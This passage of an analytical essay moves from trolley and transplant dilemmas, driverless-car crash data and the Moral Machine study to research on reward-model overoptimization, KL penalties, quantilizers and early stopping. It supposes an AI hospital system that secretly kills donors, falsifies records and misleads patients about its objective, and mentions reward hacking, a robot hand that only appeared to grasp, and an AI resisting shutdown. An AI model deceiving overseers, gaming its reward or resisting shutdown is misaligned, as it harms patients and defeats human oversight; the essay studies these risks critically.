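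The case is an objection to act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Kamm (2024) explains that nonconsequentialists can agree that outcomes matter, and even that five survivors are better than one, but they deny that the surgeon may kill to get the better outcome.

The philosopher Philippa Foot had pointed out that people do not always object to killing one to save five. If a trolley's brakes fail and it is heading for five workmen, most people think the driver may steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Foot explained the difference by saying that killing is worse than letting die. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill one rather than five, whereas a surgeon who refuses to operate only lets five people die. Thomson replied with the case of a bystander standing next to the switch. She thinks he may turn the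 trolley, even though he would kill nobody by walking away.

She then compares several cases in which one person dies and five live:

| Case | How the one person dies | Thomson's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley hits him on the side track | Permissible |
| Loop | The same, but the side track leads back to the five, and only his body stops the trolley | Permissible |
| Footbridge | The agent pushes him into the trolley's path | Wrong |
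| Hospital | Making a gas that cures the five releases lethal fumes into his room | Wrong |
| Transplant | The surgeon takes his organs | Wrong |

The loop case counts against the simple explanation that the surgeon uses her victim and the bystander doesn't. Thomson suggests instead that the bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one, by means that don't themselves violate anyone's rights. The surgeon creates a new threat, and pushing a man off a footbridge violates his rights even if he survives. Thomson admits it isn't clear to her why redirecting a threat should be an exception. A machine that only counted survivors would kill the one person in all five cases.

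### Acts and end states

A maximizer might aim for the utility monster, Parfit's world Z or the empty planet, but nobody who wanted to save lives would aim for Thomson's hospital. If the surgeon operates, five of the six people survive, and if she refuses, one does. All six would survive if the five had never fallen ill, or if she could grow new organs. The operation is only the better of two bad options, and a more powerful agent would usually have other options. Optimization by itself therefore leads away from such emergencies.

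The objection can also apply to an objective that ranks outcomes correctly. If the young man had died in an accident and his organs had saved the five, most people would think this a better outcome than one in which he lived and they died. An objective with the same ranking can still recommend that the surgeon kill him, which nearly everyone condemns.

A designer could not fix this by making the objective count killings as well as deaths, as one of Thomson's variations shows. In it, the surgeon poisoned the five patients herself to inherit their money, and now repents. If they die, she will have murdered five people, but if she operates, she will have murdered only one. Operating would therefore minimize murders, but Thomson thinks she plainly must not do it. A rule that forbids the agent to kill now would match Thomson's verdict, because it limits which acts the agent may choose instead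 of adding another item to its score.

### Relaxing the stipulations

Thomson stipulates that the surgeon's transplants always succeed. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's version, quoted in the blog post *Counterintuitive intuitions*, adds that there is no other way to save any of the five. The killing is right on an outcome-based theory only if we also assume that it has no bad side effects, which in practice means that nobody finds out.

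Defenders of utilitarianism often reply that real hospitals don't meet these conditions. *What a way to go*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that killing one to save five is right in a suitably contrived case. But it argues that doctors shouldn't kill people in real life, because the expected consequences would be bad, and that utilitarians have good reason to support laws and norms against such reasoning.

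A simple model shows how much depends on each condition. Let q be a patient's chance of surviving with a transplant, s the chance of surviving without one, d the chance that the public finds out, and L the number of lives lost if it does. The expected number of lives saved by operating is then

5(q − s) − 1 − dL.

Suppose the news would frighten 1,000 people away from hospitals, and one in fifty of them would die for lack of treatment, so that L is 20. The table relaxes one condition at a time and keeps the earlier changes:

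| Change | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| Transplants succeed 80% of the time | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| Each patient has a 10% chance of surviving anyway | 3.5 − 1 | 2.5 |
| The public has a 25% chance of finding out | 3.5 − 1 − 5 | −2.5 |

The verdict in favour of killing depends mostly on the assumption that the killing will stay secret. Uncertainty about the surgery alone reverses the verdict only if a transplant raises each patient's chance of survival by less than 20 percentage points. But if a scandal would lead to 20 deaths, a chance of discovery above 20 per cent reverses it even when the surgery is certain to work. With the less reliable surgery, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent, or to 1.25 per cent if a scandal would lead to 200 deaths.

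The result also depends on whether the optimizer counts lives or years of life. If the young man would have lived another fifty years and each of the five transplants adds only eight, the operation gains forty years of life and loses fifty, even if it is secret and certain to succeed.

These changes matter much less in the trolley case. The bystander can see who is in danger, and turning the trolley doesn't make people avoid hospitals. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* asks whether attacking someone and harming her as a side effect differ morally in any way besides their often very different probabilities of harm and benefit. If they don't, our reactions to the surgeon may come from what usually happens when people attack one another.

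The model's verdict is the one most people want, but it rests on the risk that other patients might miss their appointments. Many people would deny that this is the main thing wrong with killing the young man. A human surgeon would rarely have cause to notice the difference between the utilitarian reason and theirs. A machine might, because the utilitarian reason no longer applies when the numbers change.

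### A more capable surgeon

Suppose an AI system runs a hospital and its objective is to maximize the number of survivors. It predicts rejection so well that transplants succeed 99 per cent of the time, and it alters medical records so convincingly that a killing has only a one in a thousand chance of being discovered. With the other figures unchanged, operating saves 4.45 − 1 − 0.02 = 3.43 lives in expectation. The system meets most of the stipulations that a human surgeon could not.

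Thomson's young man turns up by luck, but an optimizer with access to ten million medical records could search for suitable donors. If one person in 100,000 matched, it would find about a hundred and could invite them all for check-ups. It would have no reason to make anybody ill, since that would put more lives at risk, and it wouldn't need to, because hospitals already have patients waiting for organs.

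However, the stipulation that killing one person is the only way to save the five gets harder to meet as the machine becomes more capable, because it is more likely to have another way to save them, such as growing organs or preventing the disease. The danger is therefore greatest from a machine that is good enough at deception to hide a killing but not good enough at medicine to save the five without one.

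Keeping each killing secret might not be enough either. If patients knew that the machine maximized survivors and could falsify records, they would have reason to stay away even if nobody ever caught it. Suppose 20 people a year died because of this fear. The machine would need about six secret operations a year to make up for those deaths. If it expected to find fewer opportunities, it would save more people by accepting a ban on killing that patients could verify. But if patients couldn't verify the ban, they would stay away whether or not the machine obeyed it, so obeying it would gain the machine nothing. It would save even more people if it could persuade patients that it had a different objective.

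### The Moral Machine

Driverless cars can show how often a machine meets a stipulated dilemma in practice. They don't test what a maximizer of human welfare would do, since their software mostly follows roads and avoids collisions, but several writers expected them to meet trolley problems. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a version in which a car is approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. Some versions include an option that kills the passenger.

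Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, showed each visitor to a website 13 accidents and asked in each case whether a car should stay on course or swerve. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

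The site's visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Awad and colleagues contrast this with rules proposed by a German ethics commission in 2017, which prohibit choosing between victims by age. They also found three clusters of countries with different patterns of preference. The visitors were not a representative sample of any country. A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the study measured only what people prefer once they are in a dilemma, and not how often cars get into one.

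Many philosophers doubt that the trolley problem is a good comparison for crashes involving autonomous vehicles, including Nyholm and Smids (2016) and Himmelreich (2018). Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, surveys the dispute and concludes that the comparison is useful at least indirectly, because working out where it fails helps to show what matters in real crashes. Unlike the bystander, who knows exactly what each option will do, a car has only uncertain estimates. Its designers also choose in advance for a whole fleet, rather than making one decision on the spot.

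Some critics think the dilemmas hardly ever arise. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that the best response in every such case is an emergency stop, so the car never has to choose a victim. The Moral Machine's example rules out that response because the brakes have suddenly failed, which adds another unlikely condition. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls arguments based on such dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use and says they should not inform engineering or policy. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, propose testing cars' common sense instead.

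Awad and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They admit that the frequency of dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate, partly because drivers who die can't tell us whether they faced one, but argue that we should agree on the rules however rare the cases are. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) adds that rarity is itself a problem, because a system that learns from examples will have seen few crashes and may not know how to respond. These are good reasons for having some rule, though a simple one such as "brake as hard as possible" might do.

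Side effects could also matter more than the dilemmas, as they did in the hospital. Nyholm reports that people want other people's cars to minimize total harm but their own to protect whoever is inside. Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the project is an obstacle to the cars' adoption. Suppose that driverless cars cause five fewer deaths per billion miles than human drivers, and that a rule of sacrificing passengers would save one extra life over ten billion miles. If the rule put people off using the cars for just 2 per cent of those miles, it would cause as many deaths as it prevented.

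### Risk on every journey

Awad and colleagues have a stronger reply, which doesn't depend on dilemmas. Even when a crash is only possible, a car has to divide the risk among the people on the road. Suppose a car overtaking a cyclist can leave a normal gap or a wide one that takes it closer to oncoming traffic. With the normal gap, three cyclists and one passenger die per billion overtakings. With the wide gap, one cyclist and two passengers die. A car that minimizes deaths leaves the wide gap, and one that puts its passengers first leaves the normal one. Almost all overtakings hurt nobody, but over a billion of them the choice of gap affects who dies.

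This is a real trade-off between lives, and an optimizer would find it easily because it only has to adjust a distance. It differs from the surgeon's case because nobody singles out a victim, and most people accept a small risk in traffic in return for being able to travel.

Recent crash data show how these risks are turning out for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed article, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and uses mileage figures from the company. It reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had. Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less common, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. So the cars don't seem to have made their passengers safer by putting other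 people at greater risk than human drivers would. But the figures don't show whether a different way of driving would have divided the remaining risk more fairly.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization. The institute counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. It ranged from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

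Such data put a rough limit on how often real dilemmas occur. If a car must choose whom to kill, the result is at least a serious crash. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, or about one per 100 million. Dilemmas of this kind can't have been more common than that, and were probably much rarer, since most serious crashes involve no choice between victims. The figure is Waymo's own and covers only the places and conditions in which its cars operate.

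The kinds of crash also suggest that automated cars rarely have to choose whom to harm. Jang's preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crashes involving several companies' automated cars with crashes involving human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, while for human drivers the two were equally common. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary 65 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. A car that is standing still when another vehicle hits it can't choose whom to harm. In 52 per cent of driverless crashes, no passenger was on board, so the car could not have faced a choice between its passenger and someone else.

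Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' own accounts and found that the model tended to adopt the companies' framing. He therefore took the rear-end result from separate data on where the vehicles made contact. Neither source shows whether a car could have hit somebody else instead. Still, some of the best-known failures involved no moral choice. Nyholm describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a white truck because the car's sensors did not distinguish the truck from the bright sky.

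### Judging the machine and its makers

People may also judge a machine's choice differently once they think about who programmed it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a trolley case set in a mine. A runaway train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Each person judged one of four agents:

| Who the respondents judged | Diverting is permissible | The agent should divert |
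|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Respondents held the robot to much the same standard as the repairman. They were less willing to approve of diverting the train when the description mentioned engineers, although the robot would do the same thing. The largest gap, 13.4 percentage points, was between what the robot should do and what the engineers should program it to do. Most people favoured diverting the train in every version. Some of the comparisons with the repairman fell just short of statistical significance.

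Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all, or may think that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule. Even someone who judges only by outcomes could reasonably worry about standing rules, because a rule for every hospital or car affects how people behave in a way that one secret act does not. We can't tell from the survey whether explicit rules trouble people more than learned behaviour, because respondents weren't told how the engineers had programmed the robot.

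Eighty-nine respondents said that the agent should divert the train even though doing so was impermissible. Thomson holds a similar view of the bystander, that he may turn the trolley but still wrongs the man it kills. A machine that gives each option a single score and picks the highest has no way to record that wrong once it has chosen.

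## Language models trained against an imperfect reward model

Nobody could run most of the earlier cases as experiments, so people could only argue about whether a search would find the extreme state. Language models allow a more direct test. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and longer training puts it under more optimization pressure.

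Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing a language model against an imperfect reward model affects the quality of its answers. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 series language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

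They optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to update the model step by step. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

### The fitted curves

To plot these results, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the model from its ordinary behaviour. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(x) is the original chance of giving answer x and π(x) is the chance after optimization, the divergence is the sum over all answers of

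π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The KL divergence of the optimized model from the original is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the optimized model gives more answers that the original would rarely have given. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

With d as the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score R:

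- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The score is zero for the original model. Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps and β how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. However, it doesn't fit well near the starting point.

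Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which delayed the damage, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. Only two sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence about much more capable models.

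Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the fall. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. If the noise in the proxy is independent and normally distributed, regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall by itself, because the gold score would keep rising.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that another kind of noise could also make the gold score fall, as the results on heavy tails would suggest. But independent heavy-tailed noise should only bring the score back to its starting level, so a fall well below zero would favour their explanation.

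### What the search found

Gao and colleagues print the answers that a small proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers compared | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling advice about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
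| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Once there were 30 answers to choose from, the proxy scored a wrong answer above the right one. But even the answer it scored highest out of 30,000 is an ordinary wrong answer, the sort a confused person might write. None of these answers is as far-fetched as the rats on heroin. Results for a single question are also noisier than the average over many, and here the gold score happens to be highest at the end.

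The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is imperfect too. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the gap between what human raters choose and what people actually want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The curves therefore show how far a proxy can depart from the signal it was trained on, and may understate how far it departs from human values.

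Gao and colleagues saw results that looked similar in a second setting, where a model answers questions with the help of the web. Zhao and colleagues found a gap between programming agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, which resembles the gap between proxy and gold scores. Their finding doesn't confirm the rise and fall in gold scores, because they compared finished agents instead of following one through training. Systems in 2026 are far more capable than those in the 2022 experiment, which Gao and colleagues thought were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their trends might no longer hold once models could do so.

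### How far each method can reach

Suppose a language model would give some absurd answer once in a billion tries, and the proxy mistakenly scores it above everything else. The chance that it turns up among 1,000 samples is about one in a million. Best-of-1,000 selects only from those samples, so it will almost never pick the absurd answer, however badly the proxy overrates it. An even chance of finding it would take about 700 million samples.

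Optimizing further with this method soon becomes impractical. If the gold score peaked at n = 1,000, then on the fitted curve it would fall back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence, or 23.6 nats, which requires choosing the best of 50 billion answers.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes the model that produces the answers:

| Method | KL divergence | Chance of the absurd answer |
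|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | At most 1 in a million |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | At most 6 in 100,000 |
| A model trained to give it half the time | 9.7 | 1 in 2 |
| A model trained to give it every time | 20.7 | Certain |

By this measure, a model that gives the absurd answer half the time is slightly closer to the original than best-of-60,000 is. KL divergence adds up all the changes to a model's behaviour, and best-of-n spreads its changes over many answers while training can concentrate them on one. Gao and colleagues similarly warn against using KL to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also more to overoptimize.

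Training can also move a model further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does, because each step starts where the last one ended. Suppose answers average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 20, and the proxy scores longer answers higher. The longest of 1,000 answers will have about 165 words. An answer of 300 words is ten standard deviations above the average, so it would appear about once in 10^23 samples. But if each round of retraining raises the average to the length of the previous round's longest answer, and the spread stays the same, the average passes 300 words in the fourth round. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps if nothing restrains it, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

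This works for length because each extra word adds a little reward. An absurd answer is still hard to find if no intermediate version raises the reward, since training can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives. A run that sampled a million answers would have a one in a thousand chance of producing our one-in-a-billion example. Reinforcement learning is therefore likely to reach extremes when each step toward them raises the reward, and to miss isolated ones even if they score higher.

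### Agents that don't look for their own errors

In these experiments, a process outside the model selects for high scores. The trained model need not be trying to score highly, just as a plant bred for height need not be trying to grow tall. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that this distinction matters for forecasts about powerful agents, which usually assume that the agent itself compares every possible plan and carries out the one it rates highest.

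He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about getting her to judge that he works hard. If the son cares about her judgement, the best plan he can think of may well be one that deceives her, so she must be able to see through every plan he might invent. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to look for plans that would fool either of them, because those plans wouldn't help him work hard.

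Turner accepts that comparing many options by an imperfect rating is dangerous. In one of his examples, a raffle winner can take either a book worth 10 or one of several widgets worth 1 each. The winner's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. With three widgets, he has about a 4 per cent chance of wrongly preferring one of them to the book. With 1,000, the chance is over 99 per cent, because he will almost certainly overrate at least one widget by enough to prefer it. But people don't usually choose by comparing so many options. Someone deciding what to work on next month might consider three projects and overrate one because of a passing mood, but that seldom does serious harm.

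A clever agent could consider far more plans than that, but Turner thinks it would also understand the danger. If it wants diamonds, it can foresee that searching every conceivable plan would turn up some that only seem to produce diamonds, so it has good reason to work on better manufacturing methods instead. He adds that a value needn't be perfect to survive. He cares about his brother imperfectly, as humans do, but doesn't expect that becoming much more intelligent would lead him to ruin his brother's life.

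Critics made several replies:

- Something has to put the right value into the agent, and it may put in a slightly different one. The boy might come to value difficulty, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. An AI system rewarded for making diamonds might come to value clear, pretty stones and fill the universe with quartz.
- Considering only a few plans is no protection in itself, because it depends on where those plans come from. If a powerful process has already selected them, the errors may be in them from the start.
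- An agent can exploit its own concepts without meaning to. Suppose a diamond-maker keeps looking for cheaper methods, and each one adds a few more impurities. It is in effect searching for the edge of what it counts as a diamond.

Turner's supporters reply to the last of these that an agent that really wanted diamonds would notice the drift and look for savings that didn't raise the question. They may be right, but the agent would be protecting its own idea of a diamond, which might differ from ours.

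Turner himself says that a superintelligent agent that cared only about something irrelevant, such as paperclips, would kill us. His argument is strongest against the claim that any imperfection in an agent's values must end in disaster. It is less reassuring about a machine whose objective is an explicit moral theory, since such a machine is usually supposed to rank every plan by a formula, which he advises against. The argument also doesn't rule out failures in training, since the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell whether or not the language model cared about its score.

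Maier and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion from a similar starting point. They criticize the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model which actually satisfies its objective. No model fully does, because the network can't represent every function, the training data are only a sample of the world, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution. For example, a vision model trained on photographs of insects among leaves may partly learn to recognize leaves. Maier and colleagues treat these gaps as further sources of error that optimization can magnify. But the same gaps also make it harder to infer that a trained system will try to maximize its written objective. A system trained to maximize total welfare might do something terrible for reasons unrelated to the Repugnant Conclusion.

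### Small errors in learned values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences in values may not be catastrophic. People differ in what they value and would probably still differ after long reflection, so human values cover a range. An AI system with values inside that range would be no worse for us, in expectation, than another human in charge. Grace also compares values to faces, which are complicated too. Image generators that learn from photographs produce convincing faces without omitting features such as the nose.

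The comparison with faces supports her claim that machines can learn something complicated, but it supports her less on optimization. An image generator produces typical faces. Finding the image that a face detector would score highest is a different task, and that image need not look like a person.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* argues against Grace from her own premise. It includes a passage about classical and negative utilitarians, who think very much alike and even read the same blogs, but would seek opposite extremes if both gained enormous power, "the one, Bliss; and the other, Nothingness". If small differences between humans would lead to such different futures, it is not reassuring that an AI system's values fall within the human range.

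Whether a small error leads to a large loss depends on how the goods trade off. The essay *When Goodharting is optimal* illustrates this with a robot that can stand on one of two squares and isn't sure which one its designers want. If rewards add up without limit, the robot should stay forever on the square that is slightly more likely to be the right one, but if each further turn on the same square is worth a little less, it should keep visiting both.

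The same reasoning applies to a machine that divides 100 units of resources between friendship and fun. Suppose that the true value is the square root of the resources for friendship plus the square root of those for fun:

| What the machine maximizes | Friendship | Fun | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true value | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| Right shape, weights 51 to 49 | 52 | 48 | 14.14 |
| Right shape, weights 60 to 40 | 69 | 31 | 13.87 |
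| No diminishing returns, weights 51 to 49 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Friendship only | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

A machine that gets the weights moderately wrong loses 2 per cent of the value. But a machine that gets the weights almost right and ignores diminishing returns does as badly as one that leaves out fun entirely. Grace's argument therefore holds for some small errors and fails for others, and we can't tell which from the size of the error alone.

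*When Goodharting is optimal* lists four conditions under which we shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects. The machine must weigh all the candidate objectives by their probability instead of pursuing only the most likely one, measure them on comparable scales, allow for diminishing returns, and include the true objective among the candidates without unfairly penalizing it. According to the essay, the last condition is the hardest to ensure, because a learning system that favours simple hypotheses will tend to assign a low probability to anything as complicated as human values. Errors are also worse when goals conflict. Friendship and fun only compete for resources, but the two kinds of utilitarian are an alarming example because keeping people happy and minimizing suffering at any cost can require opposite actions, so no compromise satisfies both.

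Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that Grace's objections have been answered elsewhere or disappear if we state the case for AI risk slightly differently. They think current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent a catastrophe. If so, the errors in learned values may not be small, and Grace's argument wouldn't apply. Grace grants that maximizing many utility functions quickly creates an interest in "controlling literally everything". Her claim about small errors is easier to defend for systems that pursue their goals less single-mindedly.

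### Penalties for straying

Designers can also limit the search on purpose. The most common method is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its ordinary behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training sooner. At any given KL distance, models trained with the penalty got a higher proxy score but no measurable gain in gold score. They caution that this result might depend on their training settings.

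A KL penalty can also fail completely. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the errors in a reward model have a heavy tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying very close to its original behaviour and being no more useful than before. A short calculation shows how. Suppose a trained model behaves normally 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise gives a rare answer that the reward model wildly overrates. With a power-law tail, let the original chance of an answer that scores s be 1/s². With an exponential tail, let it be e^(−s):

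| Tail of the error | Score of the rare answer | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Power law | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| Power law | 1 billion | 1 million | 0.034 |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Exponential | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the exponential tail, the penalty grows in proportion to the reward, so a designer can set its weight high enough to cancel the trick's gain in reward. A power-law tail lets the reward increase a thousandfold while adding almost nothing to the penalty, so no fixed weight is enough.

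This would mostly waste a chatbot's training, since 999 answers in 1,000 would be no better than before, but one outlandish act in every thousand could be a catastrophe if the machine acts in the world. Kwa and colleagues examined some existing reward models and found that their errors looked light-tailed, so the theorem is more relevant to future systems than to those models. It also concerns the policy that would score best, which training might never find, since the rare answer that scores a million has an original probability of one in a trillion.

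A different penalty would discourage this trick. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, and reported that it prevented reward hacking better in four settings, including one with human feedback. Chi-squared divergence imposes a much larger penalty for making a very rare act common. In the power-law example, the penalty is roughly the square of the gain in average reward, so a gain of 1,000 points would incur a penalty of about a million. The penalty could still fail if the tail were heavier.

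### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor proposed another limit in 2016, which she called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution of actions that we consider fairly safe, such as those a human might take. It ranks them by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. With q = 0.001, it picks from the top thousandth.

No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If a human would cause some disaster once in a billion actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will cause it at most once in a million, even if the disaster scores highest on the objective. Best-of-1,000 gives the same guarantee for much the same reason.

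A machine that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution could use a flawed moral theory fairly safely. Suppose its objective is total welfare and its base distribution is the policies that governments seriously consider. It would pick from the best thousandth of those, perhaps a vaccination programme. Replacing humanity with digital minds might score far higher, but the machine would hardly ever pick it because governments hardly ever consider it.

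If only one plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will almost certainly miss it. Lowering q to one in a trillion would help, but the guarantee would then be only that a disaster is at most a trillion times as likely as under the base distribution, which is very little protection. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. A machine that made a million independent choices, each with a one in a million chance of disaster, would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe for a machine with that much power, because an action that is harmless when one person takes it may do harm when a machine takes it everywhere at once.

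### Stopping early

The gold score rises before it falls, so the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. Neth calls one version of this "chill optimization". We build the best proxy we can, optimize it until things start getting worse, then stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. This requires us to know whether true value is going up or down, but not to measure it.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that repeated fresh starts could help a great deal. If developers collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model at regular intervals, so that training consists of k equal stages, the gold score becomes

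R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high, so four stages would give four times the improvement. This assumes that α and β stay the same from one stage to the next, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the stages get too short. Retraining also doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

Neth doubts that we would usually know when to stop. Some of what matters may be impossible to measure, and the harm may appear long after the optimization that caused it. Things can also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, or the optimizer may be doing good while somebody else does more harm. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep using a failing proxy. An AI system might also resist being switched off, though Neth thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than finding an ideal proxy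 for every situation.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose systems, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Waiting for signs of trouble is a poor plan if the trouble can't be undone. But Gao and colleagues' results somewhat weaken the claim that the breaking point is unpredictable. Their curves changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and short runs predicted the results of much longer ones. They could fit those curves only because they had a gold model to consult at every step, which nobody has for human values.
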